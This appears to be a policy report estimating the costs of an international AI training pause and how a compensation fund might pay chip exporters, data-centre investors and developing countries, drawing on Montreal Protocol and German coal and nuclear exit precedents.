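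Incremental cost is too narrow a measure of a chip exporter's loss, because a state offered $2 billion for a loss of $12.5 billion would refuse to join. Lost profit comes closest to the least a state would accept, although the profit belongs to shareholders, some of whom may live abroad. The state itself loses tax revenue, wages and its residents' dividends. Compensating for forgone growth would let the exporter claim for sales that depended on the AI boom continuing.

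A government that has invested in data centres has a different kind of claim. Its incremental cost would be modest, perhaps just moving chips to declared sites and installing monitoring equipment. Its lost profit could be zero if customers rent the same chips for inference. It might gain, because a cap on new chip production would protect old chips from competition. Written-off investment is the measure of loss that suits this claimant best, since it covers data halls that were viable only for training and sites that nobody will finish. But the fund would have to exclude projects that were going to fail anyway, or it would be compensating governments for their own poor investments.

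A developing country with no chip plants or data centres has almost nothing to claim under the first three definitions. It could ask for help with monitoring, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team says is costly relative to a small economy and wants richer members to subsidise. Its main loss is forgone growth, which nobody can observe. Even without a pause, some of the hoped-for benefits might have arrived late or gone mostly to other countries.

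Forgone growth is also a loss that every state could claim, and the largest claims would probably come from the United States and China, which the fund would need as contributors. A fund that covered it would have to limit who could claim, as the Multilateral Fund does by paying only Article 5 countries. It would be more practical to pay exporters for part of their lost profit, reimburse investors for assets they can no longer use, and give poorer countries a fixed entitlement without requiring them to prove what AI would have done for them.

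### Paying for leverage or for fairness

The cheapest rule would be to pay only the few states whose refusal would break the pause. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Under this rule, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could qualify because of their place in the supply chain, but most developing countries would not. In the four-state example, leaving out Delmar would save 10.

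Paying states for their leverage encourages them to use it. Corvia loses 45, but if the pause can work without Delmar, Corvia can demand nearly 80 before Arden and Brenna would prefer no pause. If there were three indispensable suppliers, each could make the same demand, and the payers could not meet even two of those demands. Capping payments at documented losses would give contributors grounds to refuse such demands.

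Leaving out states without leverage also creates problems. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that coalition members would have to monitor every country outside the coalition, and that companies could move forbidden research to those countries. If better methods reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous training, a state that once seemed unimportant could become important later. These are practical reasons to pay more states, but a small payment might be enough.

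Developing countries blamed richer ones for the ozone problem and, according to Kerr, also objected that they had played no part in designing the Montreal Protocol. Many could call a pause unfair on the same grounds. Companies in a few countries built the systems that worry people, and a pause would deny poorer states the benefits of better systems before they had gained much from current ones. Giving such states a stake has some precedent. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both offer members help with peaceful uses of the technology they police.

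The fairness argument is much weaker for chip exporters, which made their money by supplying hardware for the systems the treaty would stop. If those who profited from a danger should bear the cost of removing it, Taiwan and the Netherlands should receive nothing. Their claim rests on their power to obstruct the treaty, and if the fund pays them, its designers should say so openly. Paying them from the same budget as poor countries would also put the poor countries at a disadvantage, because contributors under pressure to save money would cut payments to countries that couldn't threaten the treaty.

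Sovereign investors in data centres have the weakest case. They took a commercial risk, can keep earning from existing models, and depend on foreign suppliers to replace their equipment. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it vital that states with very large numbers of AI chips join, but expects trade ties and access to technology to persuade most of them. A government that bought chips before a pause was foreseeable would have a better claim than one that bought them later.

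### Penalties instead of payment

Contributors might prefer to punish states that refuse to join instead of paying anyone. If staying out brings a penalty S, a state joins when B + T ≥ C − S. A credible penalty of 30 would reduce the payment Corvia needs from 45 to 15, and Delmar would join without payment, so the total bill would fall from 55 to 15. A successful threat also costs little because nobody has to carry it out, while compensation has to be paid every year.

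Barrett has long defended penalties. In *Why Cooperate?*, he credits the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions with solving the free-rider problem once enough countries had signed. India's case supports combining penalties with payments. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says India signed the protocol in 1992 because of both the trade rules and the promised payments.

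How well penalties work, however, depends on how many states impose them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to a global public good produces a coordination game at best, in which each state does best to join if it expects the others to join and to stay out otherwise. A threat from two or three governments may therefore persuade nobody, while the same threat from fifty could bring in nearly everyone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on outsiders' AI services to the draft treaty's chip denial and sanctions. It cites North Korea as a helpful precedent, although North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

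The formula also leaves out a moral problem. Delmar joins under threat because refusing would be worse, yet it is still 10 worse off than if nobody had proposed a pause. The coalition's main threat, denying chips, would also hurt Delmar, which has to import every chip it uses, more than Corvia, which makes them.

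## Estimating a year of losses

The first year of an AI pause would cost chip makers, chip designers and data-centre investors roughly $175 billion in income, about $95 billion of it outside the United States. These totals are illustrative calculations from published figures, and the true loss could easily be a quarter of this or twice as much. The main uncertainty is how many AI chips customers would stop buying.

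The estimate assumes the pause in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which ends frontier training but allows inference and supervised chip production. The calculation derives the fall in chip sales from the compute that a pause would free, converts the lost sales into lost income, adds lost returns on data centres, and subtracts what companies would save.

### How much compute a pause would free

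The companies that build frontier models do not use most of the world's AI chips. Figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, imply that the five largest developers used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, and about 16 million were running if installation took three months, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also by Epoch AI. On that basis, the five developers used 38% of the world's AI compute, or about half if installation took six months. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

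The five developers also use much of their compute for inference. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which covers training and research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took 60%. That share may have risen since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts training, research and internal use at 66% or more of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. But internal use includes staff running Anthropic's own model, Claude, and a pause would allow that use.

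If R&D takes 60% of compute at all five developers, it uses 23% of the world's AI compute. The central estimate rounds this up to 25% because smaller developers also train models and because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

A pause that stopped only the final training run, the one that produces a released model, would free much less compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that such runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs therefore use about 3% of the world's AI compute. Many of the experiments would fall below the treaty's limit and remain legal. The central estimate still counts all R&D as lost,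 because a developer has little reason to pay for experiments if it can never train the model they were meant to improve.

### From freed compute to lost chip sales

Freeing 25% of the world's compute could reduce chip sales by more than 25%, because owners would reuse the freed chips before buying new ones. Suppose the world has 100 chips and plans to have 300 a year later, which is about the growth rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025. It would buy 200. If a quarter of the planned 300 were for frontier R&D, a pause would cut the number needed to 225, and buyers would order only 125, a 37.5% drop in sales.

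Unmet demand for inference would reduce this loss. Anthropic says in its filing that customers want more than its compute can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By May 2026, chip rental prices had also risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If inference took up half of the 75 chips no longer needed for R&D, sales would fall by about 19%.

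It might take up less than half. Some customers are building around models they expect in a year or two, and they may want less inference if those models are never coming. The three cases below cover this range, with rounded results.

| Case | What stops | Freed chips reused for extra inference | Fall in chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Final training runs only | None | 5% |
| Central | All frontier R&D | Half | 20% |
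| High | All frontier R&D | None | 40% |

### Counting each dollar once

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from about $89 billion in the previous quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). That is an annual rate of $430 billion. South Korea's chip exports ran at an annual rate of $756 billion in November, and Taiwan's electronics exports ran at $963 billion in October. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to their latest guidance (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026).

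These figures add up to about $2.9 trillion, but the sum is meaningless because the same hardware is counted in several of them. For example, a Korean company sells memory for an AI chip. Taiwan exports the finished hardware with that memory inside, and Nvidia sells it to a cloud company, which records the purchase as capital spending.

A fund should count value added, which is what a company earns from its sales after paying other companies for parts and services. It covers wages, profits and taxes. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so hardware that sells for $100 costs it about $25. Memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the same share holds for Nvidia's costs, $100 of sales breaks down roughly like this:

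| Transaction | Amount in the statistics | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leaves South Korea | $16 | $16 |
| Finished hardware leaves Taiwan | $25 | $9 |
| Nvidia sells it to a cloud company | $100 | $75 |
| The cloud company reports capital spending | $100 | $0 |
| Total | $241 | $100 |

A fund that based its payments on the middle column would pay $241 for the loss of a $100 sale. The last column shows that most of the income from an Nvidia chip goes to its American designer, although the factories are in Asia.

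Contracts can also lead two companies to claim for one loss. Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity, mostly under deals that it can't leave unless the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. If a pause left some of that capacity idle, Anthropic would still owe the rent. The owner could show an inspector the idle machines, and Anthropic could show the wasted payments, but only Anthropic would have lost money. But from early 2027 either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, which would save Anthropic the rent and pass the loss to SpaceXAI.

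### What the exporters would lose

South Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026, more than half of its exports (The Straits Times, *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, 2026), up from $17.26 billion a year earlier (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months*, 2025). The trade ministry attributes the growth to higher memory prices and to demand for data-centre storage and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*).

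The official figures do not show how much of this income came from AI. Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that they give no separate value for high-bandwidth memory and do not divide the increase between prices and quantities. The estimate therefore counts the whole increase since November 2025, $548 billion a year, as AI-related. This leaves out the AI sales South Korea already had in 2025 and includes some growth that AI did not cause, so the errors partly offset each other.

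The same method applies to Taiwan's exports. In October 2026, Taiwan exported $32.7 billion of electronic components and $47.6 billion of information, communication and audio-visual products, a category that includes servers, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026). Annualized, their growth over the year comes to $149 billion and $241 billion. Taiwan earns much less from the servers than their full price, because much of that price pays for American chip designs and imported memory.

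The Netherlands and Japan sell machines for making chips. Japan's exports reached a record $74 billion in October, which analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Japan's exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (2026) attributed partly to semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. That total covers everything Japan sells, including cars, so it can't be the basis for a compensation claim. The table instead uses a placeholder of $40 billion a year for the two countries' AI-related income from these machines.

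| Source of income | AI-related sales a year | Assumed value added | Income at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $430 billion | 75% | $320 billion |
| South Korean chips | $548 billion | 75% | $410 billion |
| Taiwanese components | $149 billion | 60% | $90 billion |
| Taiwanese servers and similar products | $241 billion | 10% | $24 billion |
| Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines | Not estimated | Not estimated | $40 billion |

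Only Nvidia's value-added share comes from company accounts, and it is slightly too high because Nvidia also buys services. The other shares are assumptions that reflect the high profits on scarce memory and advanced chips and the thin margins on assembling other companies' parts. The table leaves out Nvidia's competitors, such as AMD and Broadcom, so it understates the American loss.

In the central case, a 20% fall in sales would cost Nvidia $64 billion. The manufacturing countries would recover some of their loss by making other products, such as memory for phones. If they recovered a fifth, South Korea would lose $66 billion, Taiwan $18 billion, and the Netherlands and Japan $6 billion together. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but on these assumptions it would lose less than a third as much as South Korea, which is earning far more from the rise in memory prices.

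Existing contracts would shift some of South Korea's first-year loss to the United States. By the end of October, Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, of which $203 billion falls due in its next financial year. It attributed most of the latest increase in these commitments to multi-year memory contracts. If Nvidia had to keep buying memory for chips it could no longer sell, Korean suppliers would keep their income for a while and Nvidia would lose more than $64 billion.

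A fall in memory prices would also hurt South Korea more than it hurt the world as a whole, because phone and computer makers elsewhere would gain most of what Korean companies lost. South Korea would still want compensation before joining, but contributors could reasonably object to covering losses that arose because their own companies paid less for parts.

### Why the starting month matters

South Korea's chip exports averaged $13.9 billion a month from January to November 2025. If the fund measured losses against that average, exports could fall 78% from their November 2026 level before South Korea could claim anything. Under the central estimate, South Korea could then claim nothing, instead of $66 billion.

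Smaller choices, such as which period to use, also affect the estimate. South Korea exported $56.47 billion of chips in October 2026, according to WAM's *Korea's ICT exports record highest-ever growth in October* (2026). Using October's increase instead of November's would reduce the Korean claim by 11%. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, 12% more than in the last one, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

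Governments would consult official forecasts before joining, and these already assume that demand for AI hardware will last. The Bank of Korea raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1% in November, citing strong exports and investment. Taiwan's statisticians expect growth of 6.51% in 2027, after more than 13% in 2026, and they list stricter American AI regulation among the risks, according to News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*. A 2025 baseline would cost contributors little but offer exporters far too little to make them join. A baseline that holds sales at their late-2026 rate is a compromise, since it includes the boom so far but not further growth.

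### Data centres and the money they would save

Companies worldwide are investing close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, according to Epoch AI. In the central case they would postpone a fifth of this, or $200 billion. Counting the whole $200 billion as a saving would more than offset the losses, implying that a pause made the world richer.

Capital spending exchanges cash for an asset, so a company that cancels a data centre gives up the asset but keeps the cash. It loses only the difference between what the data centre would have earned and what the money can earn elsewhere, not the full amount of the planned spending. If those returns are 15% and 5% a year, postponing $200 billion of projects for a year gives up $30 billion and earns $10 billion elsewhere, a net loss of $20 billion.

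This figure can be checked against a model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The model estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, so $200 billion would pay for 5.3 gigawatts. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to size, delaying all 5.3 gigawatts for a year would cost $29 billion.

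The two results are reasonably close, but there is good reason to prefer the lower one. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt facility is assumed to earn nearly $200 million a month at current rental prices, which would probably fall if a pause released large numbers of training chips for inference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also caution that their model is more reliable for trends than for any single figure.

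The four American companies account for nearly three quarters of the world's investment, so about $15 billion of the $20 billion loss would be American. Investors elsewhere, including Gulf governments, would lose about $5 billion between them. The Carnegie figure implies that a government that had financed a one-gigawatt campus would lose about $5.5 billion from a year's delay.

The fund would then have to decide how much of a delay the pause had caused. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider scenarios in which the war with Iran delays projects in the United Arab Emirates by six months or a year. A campus that was already going to open a year late would have a much weaker claim.

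This calculation assumes that data centres already in operation stay full, because companies would move existing chips from training to inference. Their owners might have to accept lower rents, but their customers would gain what the owners lost. Some sites would do much worse. Valuing them is a separate problem, for which Germany's coal and nuclear closures are useful precedents.

### What a stock-market estimate adds

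In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his median case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Sector | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
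|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Semiconductors | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | 12.0% | 0.6% |

McCluskey assumes an international pause that lasts two years from the start of 2028, cuts spending on AI training by 90%, and slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed. After the pause, he assumes regulation still holds progress to half of what it would otherwise have been. Without a pause, he assumes economic growth would gradually rise to 30% a year by 2040. He calls some of these assumptions fairly arbitrary and the growth path a guess at what markets would expect in 2028.

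Adding these falls in share prices to the first-year losses would count those losses twice, because the falls already include them, just as a plant's fall in value includes its lost profit. The falls also include lost profits from later years, when the pause might have ended. In the model, semiconductor companies lose $4.5 trillion of market value, about 26 times the central estimate of first-year losses for all groups combined.

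The length of the pause makes little difference to McCluskey's result. The S&P 500 falls by 27.5% if the pause lasts one year and 29.6% if it lasts four. The regulation that follows the pause matters more, and the index falls by 24.5% if it is weak and 30.3% if it is aggressive. Most of the lost market value therefore comes from slower growth after the pause, which a fund for the pause itself would not obviously have to cover.

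His revenue figures are more useful for a first-year estimate. His high-growth AI segment earns $1.52 trillion in 2028 without a pause and $911 billion with one, which is 40% less and matches the high case for chip sales. The first-year loss is therefore $604 billion against his no-pause forecast, but only $19 billion, or 2%, against 2027 revenue. The choice of baseline changes the estimate by a factor of about 32.

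The longer-range figures are less reliable. One line of the model's output implies that the AI sector would lose $840 trillion in market value, nearly twelve times the model's value for the whole S&P 500. The estimate is one investor's forecast, based on unusually high expectations for AI, and it supports the high case more than the central one.

### What developing countries would forgo

A developing country's forgone growth depends on how much growth AI would have added and how much of that required new models. In McCluskey's three scenarios, 25%, 50% or 80% of AI's near-term economic value depends on new frontier training. The following example applies these percentages to a group of countries with a combined income of $20 trillion a year, using invented growth figures.

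| Growth that AI would have added in the year | Share that needed new models | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 25% | $5 billion |
| 0.3 percentage points | 50% | $30 billion |
| 1 percentage point | 80% | $160 billion |

Even the figure in the last row is low compared with McCluskey's path towards 30% growth. All three figures would seem too low to someone who shared his expectations and too high to someone who expected little from AI, and an auditor could not settle the disagreement.

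In the first year, the loss would probably be near the low end. Hospitals, schools and companies could still adopt existing models they had not yet used, and chips no longer used for training would make inference cheaper. Many of those models are free to download, and The Epoch Brief puts the best of them only about four months behind the leading closed ones. Over a longer pause, countries would run out of new ways to use the same models, and their losses would grow.

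This loss is forgone growth, so it should stay out of the main total. The exporters' figures measure income at the late-2026 rate and exclude any later growth. Including forgone growth for only one group would make the totals impossible to compare.

### The first-year total

All the amounts below are illustrative arithmetic, in billions of dollars, after the savings and the income from other products.

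| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip design (Nvidia only) | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| South Korea | 16 | 66 | 131 |
| Taiwan | 5 | 18 | 36 |
| Netherlands and Japan | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| American data-centre investors | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Other data-centre investors | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **44** | **174** | **348** |
| **Total outside the United States** | **24** | **95** | **190** |
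| Developing countries' forgone growth (not in the totals) | 5 | 30 | 160 |

If the United States pays into the fund and makes no claim, total losses outside the United States are the better guide to the fund's budget. Covering those losses for one year would cost $95 billion, more than twenty times what the Multilateral Fund has approved in its history.

The total depends most on how far chip sales fall, which accounts for the whole difference between the three main columns. South Korea's AI income is the next largest uncertainty. The central estimate treats the entire rise in Korean chip exports as AI-related. An alternative is to count only the memory inside Nvidia's products, which is worth about $68 billion a year based on the cost shares above. That would reduce South Korea's loss from $66 billion to $8 billion and the total outside the United States to $37 billion.

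The draft treaty permits a cap on chip production, which could push total losses far above the high case. If the cap allowed only replacements for worn-out chips, a world with 100 chips that each last five years would buy 20 in a year, instead of the 200 in the earlier example. Sales would fall by 90%, and the central total would rise to about $780 billion if the other assumptions held. Higher rents would offset part of that loss for owners of existing chips, but not for the countries that make chips.

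## Pricing stranded data centres and chip plants from the German coal and nuclear exits

Germany has paid the owners of power plants it closed by law in three ways. It negotiated lump sums for lignite plants, held auctions for hard-coal plants, and paid nuclear operators only after a decade of litigation. Under an AI pause, some data centres and chip plants would likewise become stranded assets, losing their value before the end of their useful lives because the rules changed.

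### The negotiated price for lignite

Lignite is a low-grade coal that power stations burn close to the mine because it is not worth transporting. Germany's coal exit law of August 2020 ends all coal-fired power generation by 2038 at the latest. It promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, which together owned 90% of the country's lignite capacity. Both companies signed contracts giving up the right to challenge the terms in court.

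RWE put its loss at €8.7 billion, made up of €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024). Germany also based its first calculation on lost profits, but assumed that the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years without the law. The European Commission doubted that anyone could forecast profits so far ahead, and in December 2022 Germany submitted a calculation covering a much shorter period.

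The new calculation covered nine RWE units that had already closed or would close by March 2025. For each unit, consultants multiplied its likely output by the prices at which traders were selling electricity for future delivery, then subtracted the cost of carbon permits, mining and running the plant. They lowered the electricity price by 1.7% for 2023, rising to 3.2% for 2026, because keeping the plants open would have increased the supply of power. They also discounted the profits at 7.5% a year, since money that arrives later is worth less. In present value, the lost profits came to €2.2 billion, while RWE's ten instalments, the last due at the end of 2029, came to €1.7 billion.

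The €2.6 billion had already been in the law for two years before this calculation, which showed only that the payment was smaller than the loss. That result depended heavily on when the consultants looked at prices. By contrast, Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020), in *Einordnung der geplanten Entschädigungszahlungen für die Stilllegungen deutscher Braunkohlekraftwerke*, had found in June 2020 that lignite plants were increasingly unable to cover even their fixed costs and would soon have had reason to close anyway. By their formula, which they called generous, LEAG's payment was about €1 billion too high. RWE's was €0.9 billion too high if adapting its mines cost €1 billion, but about right if it cost €2 billion.

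Then the energy crisis raised the average German electricity price from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, far outpacing the rise in carbon prices. RWE closed one unit at the end of 2020, before prices rose, and Germany claimed no lost profits for it. The critics were probably right about the market at the time, but the owners of plants that closed later gave up much more profit than they had expected. A lump sum agreed in advance depends on a forecast of prices, and chip prices can move as sharply as electricity prices.

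Germany later changed LEAG's payment to reduce that risk. The Commission approved the change on 18 November 2025, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants*. Germany first pays LEAG for the fixed costs of closing early, such as support for workers and extra work on the mines, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains. A formula will determine LEAG's lost profits when each plant closes, and the payments can now total at most €1.75 billion. Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out* puts the post-mining costs at about €1.2 billion and the conditional part at up to €550 million.

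### Why the European Commission had to approve it

European Union law generally prohibits governments from subsidising companies unless economic development justifies it (DW, *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit*, 2023). Otherwise, a government could use "compensation" to favour one company over its competitors. The European Commission therefore asked what RWE would have received if Germany had ordered the closures, and concluded that German law would have required no payment.

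Germany had restricted what RWE could do with its plants but had not taken them, and German owners normally have to accept such restrictions without compensation. The exception is a restriction that places an extreme burden on particular owners, and even then the state should first consider giving them time to adapt. RWE would have written off the cost of 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed. The other two would still have had a book value of about €570 million, but RWE had 7.5 years' notice of their closure. The European Commission also cited a 2009 German ruling against an egg producer that had expected to recover its investment over 15 to 20 years. The court held that owners have no right to be protected from new laws for as long as it takes to recover an investment.

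All of Germany's €2.6 billion in compensation to RWE counted as state aid. The European Commission approved it in December 2023 because RWE would not have closed profitable plants so early without it, and because it was less than RWE's lost profits. That was true even after the Commission excluded the profits claimed for 2026. If the Dutch government passed money from an AI fund to ASML, the Commission would probably want to examine that payment too.

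The calculation left out the value of RWE's consent. Germany could plan closures without fear of a lawsuit, and in 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. Germany considered that RWE's income from running two older units for another 15 months, when electricity prices were high, partly made up for the earlier closures.

### Closure auctions for hard coal

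Hard coal is easy to transport and has many buyers, so power station owners could compete for payments to close their plants. Owners bid a price per megawatt of capacity, and winners received what they had bid. When there were too many bids, the regulator divided each price by the plant's past carbon emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first. A plant with higher emissions per megawatt could therefore beat a cleaner one that had bid less.

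Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) reports that the regulator sought 4,000 megawatts of coal capacity for closure and accepted 4,788. Winning bids averaged €66,259 per megawatt, against a ceiling of €165,000, and the total cost was about €317 million. Half of the capacity came from modern units, according to S&P Global (2020). Two of them, at Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened in 2015 (Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender*). The book value of such new plants would have been high, but their owners' bids showed that they expected to earn little from running them.

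RWE's €2.6 billion covered about 8.8 gigawatts, or €295,000 per megawatt, more than four times the first auction's average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because lignite plants had cheaper fuel and closing them also affected the mines, but negotiating with a company that had no competitor was still expensive.

Auctions also lowered the price less as competition weakened. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) recorded more bids than the regulator needed in the second round and winning prices well below the ceiling. In the third, even the highest bidder won, and the average rose to about €103,000, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German coal exit on track despite weak third phaseout tender*. Bids in that round ranged from zero to €155,000. The zero bid presumably came from an owner that wanted to stop burning coal anyway.

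To encourage owners to bid early, Germany lowered the maximum payment in later rounds and threatened to close the remaining plants without compensation. By the seventh and last round, the highest winning bid was €85,200 per megawatt (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process*, 2023). Owners offered only about 280 of the 542 megawatts the regulator wanted, so it ordered the oldest plant on its list, a unit of nearly 780 megawatts, to stop burning coal 30 months later without payment. Over all seven rounds, owners of 41 plants won payment for closing about 10.7 gigawatts, while three plants with another 1.4 gigawatts were ordered to close without payment. Any further closures will be by order alone.

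In 2020, the European Commission approved Germany's hard coal closure auctions on the grounds that competition would keep payments to the minimum. It did not decide whether the auctions were state aid (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid*). Critics objected that the state might pay for unprofitable plants to close, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European Commission greenlights German hard coal exit tenders*. An auction still allows such payments but makes them smaller, because an owner that is losing money has reason to bid low.

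### What the nuclear operators won

Germany's nuclear exit shows what can happen when a government closes plants first and settles compensation later. A 2002 law had banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce. In 2010 the government raised these caps. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it cancelled the increase and set a closing date for each reactor, with no compensation for the owners.

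The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit itself in 2016 but found parts of the law unconstitutional. It distinguished between what the operators had been promised, what they had spent and what they had hoped to earn:

| Claim | Compensable? |
|---|---|
| Electricity allowed under the 2002 law that companies could no longer produce before the closing dates | Yes |
| Investments made in reliance on the 2010 increase, which the reversal then devalued | Yes |
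| Profits expected from the extra electricity allowed in 2010 | No |

The legislature tried to repair the law in 2018, but the court ruled in 2020 that the amendment had failed. Meanwhile, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall had brought a claim against Germany before an international tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors. Germany settled with the operators for €2.4 billion in March 2021, according to Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case*, and the settlement also ended Vattenfall's claim.

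RWE argued that its lignite plants deserved the same protection. The European Commission disagreed because no law had ever promised lignite operators a fixed amount of future production. Lexxion objects that the Commission gave too little weight to the nuclear case when it opened its investigation. The objection has some force, because a government deciding whether to settle has to consider the chance that it will lose in court, and Germany had just learned from a ten-year dispute over the nuclear exit how expensive losing could be.

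An AI company's claim would depend on what governments had put in writing. A company that built a data centre because it expected demand to grow would be in a similar position to RWE. If a statute or contract had guaranteed it several years of frontier training, its claim would be more like the nuclear operators' claims.

### What governments would owe owners anyway

A government that joined a pause could owe private owners money even without an international fund, and its own property law would determine how much. American courts would probably treat a training ban as regulation, not as the kind of seizure for which the Takings Clause normally requires payment. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 *Penn Central* decision, they would weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. An owner that could still sell inference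 would have a weak claim based on the size of its loss.

An owner's expectations also depend on how much warning it had. According to a study for Germany's environment ministry, which the European Commission cited, coal investments made after 2010 deserved little special protection because the government had by then signalled that it would limit coal. The same argument would apply to an owner that bought chips after governments had begun negotiating a pause.

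Foreign owners can also turn to investment treaties, which allow an investor from one member state to seek damages from another before international arbitrators, often for expropriation or unfair treatment. LEAG and its parent companies argued that the Energy Charter Treaty entitled them to compensation for the lignite closures, but the waiver in the contract meant that no tribunal had to decide. A foreign fund that owns a data centre may have a treaty claim while a domestic company has none, and some foreign owners come from countries that have no such treaty with the host.

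These duties could lead to owners being paid twice. Suppose a government receives $5 billion from the fund for a data centre's losses and passes it to the owner, which then wins another $5 billion from a tribunal. The pause agreement could prevent this by requiring owners to waive other claims, as RWE and LEAG did, before they accept money. It should also base payments on the fund's own rules instead of reimbursing whatever national courts award. Otherwise, contributors would pay more to countries with stronger property rights for the same loss.

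### Valuing a data centre

A hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre cost $38 billion, Epoch AI's figure for a site of that size. The other numbers in this example are invented. The chips and networking cost $26 billion and last five years, while the buildings and power equipment cost $12 billion and last twenty. When the pause starts, the centre is two years old and has been earning $10 billion a year after running costs, mostly from frontier training.

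The chips have a book value of $15.6 billion and the buildings $10.8 billion, for a total of $26.4 billion. A fund that paid this amount would overpay, because the owner keeps the site and can use it for inference. The loss depends on how much the owner earns from inference. The table shows three possibilities, in billions of dollars, with future income discounted at 7.5% as in RWE's case. The estimates include income only from the chips' remaining three years and assume the buildings will be worth their book value at the end of that period.

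| Method | Inference earns 7 a year | Inference earns 3.5 a year | No inference income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full book value | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Write-down (book value minus what the site is still worth) | 1.0 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Lost profit | 7.8 | 16.9 | 26.0 |
| Lowest auction bid | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

In every case, lost profit exceeds the write-down by $6.8 billion, which is the profit the owner expected beyond recovering its investment and earning a 7.5% return. The European Commission reads German law as giving an owner no right to that profit, and possibly no right even to the write-down. A fund meant to treat investors fairly without guaranteeing their expected profits could therefore compensate them for the write-down, which is small if the site adapts well to inference.

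An auction would make sense if governments wanted to retire chips as well as ban training, perhaps because they could not monitor all the chips. The ban itself would apply to everyone, so nobody would need to bid for it. The last row assumes that a winning bidder must switch off its chips permanently and that the government would otherwise force it to do so a year later without payment. The owner would therefore accept any amount above one year's inference income. If compulsory closure were three years away, the owner of the busiest site would want at least $18.2 billion.

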